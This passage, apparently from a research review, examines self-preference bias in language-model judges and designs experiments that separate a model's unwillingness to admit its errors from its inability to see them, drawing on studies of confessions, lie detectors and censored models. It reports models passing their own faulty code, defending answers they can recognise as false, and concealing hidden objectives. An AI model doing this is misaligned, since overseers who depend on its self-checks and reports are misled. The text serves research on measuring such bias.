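| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
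| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight judges clearly favoured their own answers, nine clearly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. The average over all 20 was less than 2 points, but individual judges can still have large biases, because opposite biases cancel in the average.

Subtracting the baseline seems to correct mainly for a judge's indecision, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes the judge's general taste in style. In a pair of other models' answers, either one can serve as the given answer, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever its taste. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would therefore still get a positive score. Llama 3.2 3B's score of zero reflects inconsistency rather than fairness, because it chose its own answer in both orders only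 0.7% of the time and its baseline was also 0.7%.

The equal pairs may not be quite equal either. The scores from GPT-5 and Gemini agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66), although human experts sorted difficult pairs into equal and unequal in the same way 79.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent modesty could therefore partly reflect a sound judgment that the other answers were better.

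### Marking against explicit criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether self-preference survives when judges mark one answer against pass/fail criteria. This is closer to fresh-context re-asking than comparing two answers is, because the judge gives a yes/no verdict on a single text. A question such as "Does this text contain a comma?" also leaves no room for taste, unlike a choice between two answers.

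Twelve models wrote answers and judged them. One test had 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Another had 177 programming problems, where the judges had to decide whether the code met each of 5,685 tests. The researchers counted how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion it had actually failed, and calculated

ratio = rate of false passes for its own answers ÷ average rate for unrelated models' answers

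A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They also used medical conversations with more subjective criteria, where a majority vote of five judges served as the reference:

| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
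| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

For simple instructions, the ratios were mostly close to 1, and only two of the twelve were clearly above it. For code, most judges' ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in unrelated models' code. The ratio is this large partly because GPT-5 missed very few failures in other models' code. If a judge misses 1% of other models' failures, missing 20% of its own is enough for a ratio of 20.

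GPT-5 also writes better code than most of the other models, so its failures may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them, and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio fell to about 14 in the two hardest groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in those groups, neither clearly different from 1, but stayed higher in the easier groups.

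Pombal and colleagues conclude that difficulty doesn't explain the bias. Their conclusion is convincing for difficulty in general, but not for difficulty specific to one judge. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it will write code that fits its misreading and then judge that code correct, even if the other judges can easily see the failure. It might also pass another model's code with the same misreading. We could check this with a matched answer to the same problem, but the paper uses failures on any problem in the group for comparison.

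On the instruction test, pairwise comparison produced much stronger self-preference than pass/fail marking or scoring, perhaps because a judge can more easily tell its own answer from another when it sees them side by side. More reasoning effort didn't reduce the bias there. On the medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more out of 100 than its general leniency would explain, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more. Criteria about communication or emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

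### Likely size and where it is largest

The matched answers give the best estimate of the typical size, because they control for both quality and the judge's trouble with a question. The averages below come from the results of Roytburg and colleagues and give each judge equal weight:

| Test | Judges | Average excess in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 3 | +11.0 | +9.1 to +12.3 |
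| Knowledge | 11 | +6.9 | −12.6 to +23.3 |
| Open-ended requests | 8 | +6.6 | −2.3 to +22.9 |
| Translation | 3 | +4.8 | +3.1 to +8.1 |
| Code | 11 | +4.4 | −0.4 to +10.3 |
| Maths | 11 | +2.0 | −5.1 to +20.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | −2.5 | −7.6 to +6.5 |
| News summaries | 2 | −20.7 | −22.8 to −17.8 |

Apart from the news summaries, the remaining self-preference averages about 5 points. For an individual judge, 10 to 20 points is common enough that a researcher can't ignore it, and the figure can also be negative. Larger models tend to show more self-preference within the Qwen and Llama families, but size and general ability predict it poorly across families. Yang and colleagues found no clear link between the quality of a model's answers and its bias.

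An older model's self-preference may not predict that of a newer version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself in the scores that Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself among the 20 judges that Yang and colleagues tested. The two studies use different methods, which may explain part of the difference. Most of the judges in the matched comparison date from 2024, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

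Self-preference seems to be largest when a judge chooses between two answers, and in those choices it is larger for truthfulness, knowledge and open-ended requests than for maths. The knowledge figures are the most relevant to re-asking a model about a date. On knowledge questions, the judges gave their own wrong answers 49% of the vote on average and matched wrong answers from other models about 42%, so most of their support for their own errors would have gone to another model's error too. Marking a single claim as correct or incorrect probably leaves even less room for favouritism. When a model endorses its own mistaken 1859 in a fresh context, it is therefore usually more likely that the model can't see the error than that it favours its own answer.

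## Separating unwillingness to admit an error from inability to see it

A controlled version of the test needs one more verdict, on the same mistakes by a different author. Suppose a researcher collects 100 false claims by one model and, for each, a matched claim in which another model makes the same mistake in answer to the same question. The first model judges its own claims in the original conversations and again in fresh contexts. It judges the matched claims in fresh contexts only:

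| Claim | Setting | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Original conversation | 80% |
| The model's own | Fresh context | 55% |
| Matched claim by another model | Fresh context | 45% |

The first rate then splits into three parts:

80 = (80 − 55) + (55 − 45) + 45 = 25 + 10 + 45

The model's endorsement of the mistakes falls by 25 points when the researcher removes the conversation, and by another 10 when the text is another model's. The model still accepts 45% of the mistakes at that point, which is the best estimate of inability. Unwillingness that depends on the conversation can account for at most the first 25 points. Without the matched claims from the other model, the researcher would count all 55 points that remain after removing the conversation as inability.

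### What the subtraction assumes

The matched claim has to contain the same mistake, which is a stricter match than Roytburg and colleagues required in their main results.

Very short claims create the opposite problem, because two models may word them identically. If both wrote "The Suez Canal opened in 1859", any difference between the endorsement rates for the two texts is chance. The comparison can only detect self-preference if the wording differs, so it suits a claim with a sentence of explanation better than a bare date. Matched claims also exist only for mistakes that two models share, which are probably the more tempting ones. All three rates should come from matched claims, so they may not hold for mistakes that only one model makes.

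The split also assumes that authorship adds the same 10 points in both settings. Khullar and colleagues found that the own-turn effect is largest when the text really is the model's own, so authorship may add more in the original conversation than in a fresh context. To check this, the researcher can measure a fourth rate by replacing the model's claim in its own turn of the original conversation with the matched claim. Suppose the model endorses 60% of these planted claims. The conversation then adds 15 points to another model's claims (60 − 45) but 25 to the model's own, so 10 of the 25 points appear only when the model's own text is in its own turn. However, the model may react to a planted claim as text it didn't write.

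A fall of 25 points in the average could mean that the model changed its verdict on 25 claims, or that it stopped endorsing 35 and started endorsing 10 others. Endorsement rates for each claim would show which happened. The 45 points may also include a general tendency to say "yes", which is why the true claims described earlier need the same treatment.

Small samples also make the 10-point gap uncertain. With 100 claims and one independent verdict on each, its 95% margin of error is about 14 points. Comparing the claims pair by pair narrows the margin if verdicts on the same mistake tend to agree.

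### A second judge from another family

Even when two models make the same mistake, one may explain it more convincingly. A second judge from an unrelated family can help measure this difference. Suppose it reads the same texts in fresh contexts and endorses the first model's claims 6 points more often than the other model's matched claims. It wrote neither set, so the 6 points probably reflect how persuasive the texts are. If so, only 4 of the 10 points by which the first model favored its own claims are self-preference. The other 6 are closer to an inability to see the error, because the wording would have misled the model whoever had written it.

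*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that scientists make to AI agents, gives this correction as a formula. For each judge that is also a contestant,

self-preference = (its score for itself − its score for others) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' score for others)

The subtraction removes the judge's general strictness and the quality that all the judges can detect. For Grok 4.5, it left 0.11 points, which the paper calls negligible.

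*IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of nutrition questions in Indonesian, leaves it unclear whether GPT-4o mini favored OpenAI's systems as a judge. It scored systems from companies other than OpenAI 0.186 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, so it was the more lenient judge. The gap was 0.125 points wider for OpenAI's systems, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Only four of the 22 systems came from OpenAI, too few to rule out a real preference.

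The second judge has preferences too. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares judges with human voters and reports that one judge, Luna, didn't favour its own provider's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's. If a researcher used Luna to correct a Claude model's verdicts, Luna's gap would be too large, so the correction would hide some of Claude's self-preference. A second judge related to the author of the matched claims would cause the opposite error. *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests chatbots as emotional companions, therefore uses comparison systems from families that none of its judges belong to. With that baseline, GPT-5.1 favoured other OpenAI systems by 0.169 points in English and 0.263 in Chinese.

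The second judge should also be about as fallible as the first. A judge that gets the canal's opening date right will reject both versions of the 1859 claim, however well one is written. Its gap will be close to zero, so the correction will change almost nothing.

### Rewording the claim or leaving it out

The researcher can try to remove differences in persuasiveness instead of measuring them with a second judge. A third model rewrites the first model's own claims and the matched claims in one plain style, and the first model judges them again. If the 10-point gap disappears, the wording probably caused it. If the gap remains, the claims may still differ in content.

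When rewriting, the third model might correct 1859 to 1869 without flagging the change, add a hedge such as "around", or spoil a good explanation. The researcher therefore has to check every rewritten claim against the original. A second judge also helps. If rewording lowers its endorsement of the same texts as much as the first judge's, the rewording has probably made the texts less convincing in general. Mahbub and Feng used a similar check for their synonym changes.

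The researcher can ask "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" without showing the model the text. This is most useful for the 45 points, where the model accepts the mistake from either author. If the model answers 1859 again, it is more likely that it can't see the error, while an answer of 1869 shows that it can produce the right date. But the researcher can't subtract these results from the endorsement rates, because recalling a date is a different task from judging one.

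Each control adds requests. With 20 samples per claim in each setting, the costs are:

| Part of the test | Requests per claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Own claim in both settings | 40 | Can't separate self-preference from inability |
| Matched claim | 20 | Exists only for shared mistakes |
| Second judge for both texts | 40 | Has preferences of its own |
| Reworded versions of both texts | 40 | Rewording may change the claim |
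| Question without the claim | 20 | Recall is harder than recognition |

That makes 160 requests per false claim, or 32,000 for a study with 100 false and 100 true claims. Even then, the 4 points that remain after the second judge's correction would be very uncertain. If the verdicts were independent, a margin of error of 4 points would require about 2,400 false claims with one verdict on each.

Extra samples of the same claims don't solve this, because they don't add new mistakes. Żatuchin calculates a similar limit for studies in which several models judge one another's texts. With five models and 200 trials for each pairing of writer and judge, a study has a 66% chance of detecting a 5-point self-preference. Raising this to 85% takes 3,000 trials per pairing, or 75,000 in all. Eight models with 200 trials per pairing reach 86% with only 12,800 trials in all. Some judges react differently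 to some writers, and repeating the same pairing doesn't average that out.

### How self-preference weakens an endorsement

Bayes' rule shows how much a verdict in a fresh context should change a researcher's mind. Suppose it is equally likely at the start that the model can and can't see a given error. If it can't, it endorses the claim in a fresh context 90% of the time. If it can, it does so 10% of the time. After an endorsement,

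probability of inability = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose that self-preference makes the model endorse 40% of the errors it could otherwise see. The same calculation gives 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. A rejection loses much less of its value:

| Endorsement of errors the model can see | Chance of inability after an endorsement | Chance of ability after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
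| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 82% | 89% |
| 40% | 69% | 86% |

Self-preference makes a model more likely to endorse its own errors, so a rejection is still informative when it comes.

The starting odds that the model can't see its error matter as well. Hu and colleagues found that small models could answer correctly in nearly 70% of cases when asked separately about a fact they had got wrong. Using this as a guide, a researcher would start with a 30% chance of inability. An endorsement then raises that chance to 79% for a model that endorses 10% of the errors it can see, but only to 49% for one that endorses 40%.

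A figure as high as 40% would probably require an excess well above the average. The average excess in the matched comparisons was about 5 points, across both errors the models could detect and errors they couldn't. If the model already endorses nearly all the errors it can't detect, most of the excess must come from those it can. With equal numbers of each, a 5-point average could mean about 10 points among the detectable errors, which would raise the figure from 10% to 20%. The largest excess, 23 points, could raise it past 40%. But these excesses were measured in choices between two answers and are probably too high for a verdict on one short claim.

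If a model reliably favours an explanation because of its wording, it will endorse that explanation in most of twenty fresh contexts. Repeating the question therefore shows the researcher that the verdict is stable, but not why the model reached it.

### Asking for a confession in the same conversation

An option that takes less work is to ask the model in the original conversation whether it made an error. Researchers sometimes call the answer a confession. The original conversation contains information that a fresh context lacks, such as the user's instructions or a record of whether the model ran a test it reported. But the claim is also still in the model's own turn, where self-attribution bias is strongest.

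The two ways of asking can give very different results. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reports this for two Qwen3 models whose training has led them to give false answers on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. When the researchers presented the answers as another model's, both models sorted true from false almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which lacks this censorship. When they asked each model to confess in the same conversation, the larger one still did fairly well but accused itself of more errors it hadn't made. The smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

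*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result: models detected lies better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied in a transcript than when asked "Did you lie?" The wording may not explain all of the difference, because the simplest third-person prompt also let the model explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, while the simplest direct prompt asked for a single letter. Still, it would be useful to add a setting in which the exchange is pasted into the user's turn of a new conversation. This moves the claim out of the model's own turn but keeps the user's instructions and any pressure, so it could show whether the claim's placement or the instructions and pressure account for more of the 25 points.

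Training can make a language model confess more often. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors when asked, and it then also admitted hidden objectives that researchers had told it to conceal.

A model's fluent admission of error isn't evidence that it has good judgment, though. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models guessed which text a teenager had written, then learned the answer and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was by far the most likely to mention stereotypes, often to say that it had relied on them. Yet in separate blind tests it was the least accurate model and the most confident. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found a bias in the other direction, with models predicting less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general.

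### What a rejection in a fresh context shows

If a model defends the date 1859 in the original conversation but rejects it in nineteen of twenty fresh contexts, while accepting true dates of similar difficulty, it can evidently tell that 1859 is wrong. Its defence is arguably dishonest, because the user asked directly and the model gave the wrong verdict when it was able to give the right one. If the conversation also gave it a reason to mislead, Ren and colleagues would count the defence as a lie. The censored Qwen models come close to this, because their training favours the false answers and they can usually recognise those answers as false.

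But a model that can recognise an error may not have recognised it at the time. GPT-4, for example, may never have checked the false factor it gave for 9677, which it later rejected when Zhang and colleagues asked about it separately. This explanation is less plausible if the model was directly asked to check, though models can also fail to identify a wrong line in their own reasoning.

The conversation may also have changed what the model took to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They suggest that the first instruction changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answers were false but honest. When the instructions came from MASK's role-play scenarios, Gemini almost always gave its real identity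 once told it could stop role-playing. A researcher could test the Suez claim the same way. If the model drops 1859 as soon as the user ends the role-play, it was probably playing a role.

Even a model that has the right date may defend the wrong one without aiming to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues compare this with animal behaviour. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, whether or not it understands what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what the opponent believes. An observer can tell these cases apart by changing what the audience believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit.

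The Suez case allows a similar experiment. In some copies of the conversation, the user could mention having a reliable encyclopaedia open, without giving the date. A model that defended 1859 to mislead the user would then have less reason to do so, but one that habitually defends its earlier statements should still defend the date. The result would only be suggestive, because mentioning an encyclopaedia might also make the model more careful.

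A contradiction between a model's answers in two contexts is poor evidence that the model is lying. To build a collection of lies, Hopkins and colleagues first looked for answers under pressure that conflicted with the model's neutral answers. When GPT-5 reviewed these cases with all the background information, about 25% of the labels changed. Some apparent lies were probably random changes of answer. Labels changed most often (46%) in cases where a model judged a message differently because the prompt presented it as the model's own. These cases are close to the comparison in the first two rows of the three-rate table.

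Cooney, Africa and Irving conclude in *Did you lie?* (2026) that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, which limits their use for telling whether a model sees an error it won't admit. They tested four detectors on 13 models trained to lie, after checking the models' written reasoning to confirm that the models still held the true belief. The best detector, another model that reads this reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. The detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse.

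### What an endorsement in a fresh context leaves open

If the model endorses 1859 again, the charitable reading is that it made an honest mistake. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this kind of mistake with a referee who wrongly believes, out of paranoia, that someone has taken a bribe. A call based on that belief is untrue, but the referee is honest because he believes it.

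An endorsement doesn't prove that the model holds such a belief, however. Self-preference, a tendency to answer "yes" or the familiarity of the year could each produce one. The model may also lack a single belief about the date. Suppose it gives 1859 a probability of 55% and 1869 a probability of 40%. Asked "Is this correct?" about 1859, it could honestly answer yes if it takes the question to mean "Is this the most likely date?" and no if it takes it to mean "Are you sure?"

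A fresh context removes only the reasons to mislead that came from the earlier conversation, and training can also supply reasons. The censored Qwen models gave false answers to ordinary questions, with no earlier conversation to defend. If a researcher asked such a question again, the model might well repeat the falsehood and seem unable to answer correctly. Asking the model to judge the answer as if another model had written it would reveal more.

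### Whether stable leniency is a fault in itself

One reply is that intent hardly matters. An examiner who always gives their own pupils higher marks is unfair, even if they believe the pupils deserve them. By the same reasoning, a model that reliably excuses its own errors has a fault of character, whatever the cause. The consequences support this view. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model that is lenient about its own actions can let harm through much as a model colluding with its copies would, but they warn against treating such leniency as decisive evidence of scheming.

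A model's leniency toward its own claims may be only a product of training, as *Self-Correction Bench* suggests for models that leave their own errors uncorrected. It can still be a fault, because we call people's unfair habits faults even when they acquired them from their upbringing and can unlearn them.

A better objection is that a character trait should show up across many situations, and many of the measured biases don't. Khullar and colleagues found large shifts in models' ratings of their own code, but only a modest and inconsistent bias for open-ended questions. Telling a model that it had written a patch also changed its ratings much less than leaving the patch in the model's own turn. That is odd if the model favours the work because it is its own. If the leniency depends on where the work appears in the conversation, the remedy is to move the work rather than to change the model's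 character.

The reply is therefore strongest for a model that still favours its own claims across subjects, question forms and turns once quality and persuasiveness are controlled for. Such a model would be a biased judge, and its developers would have good reason to correct the bias or use another model as the checker. The bias wouldn't show that the model is lying, because it could believe its own biased judgments.
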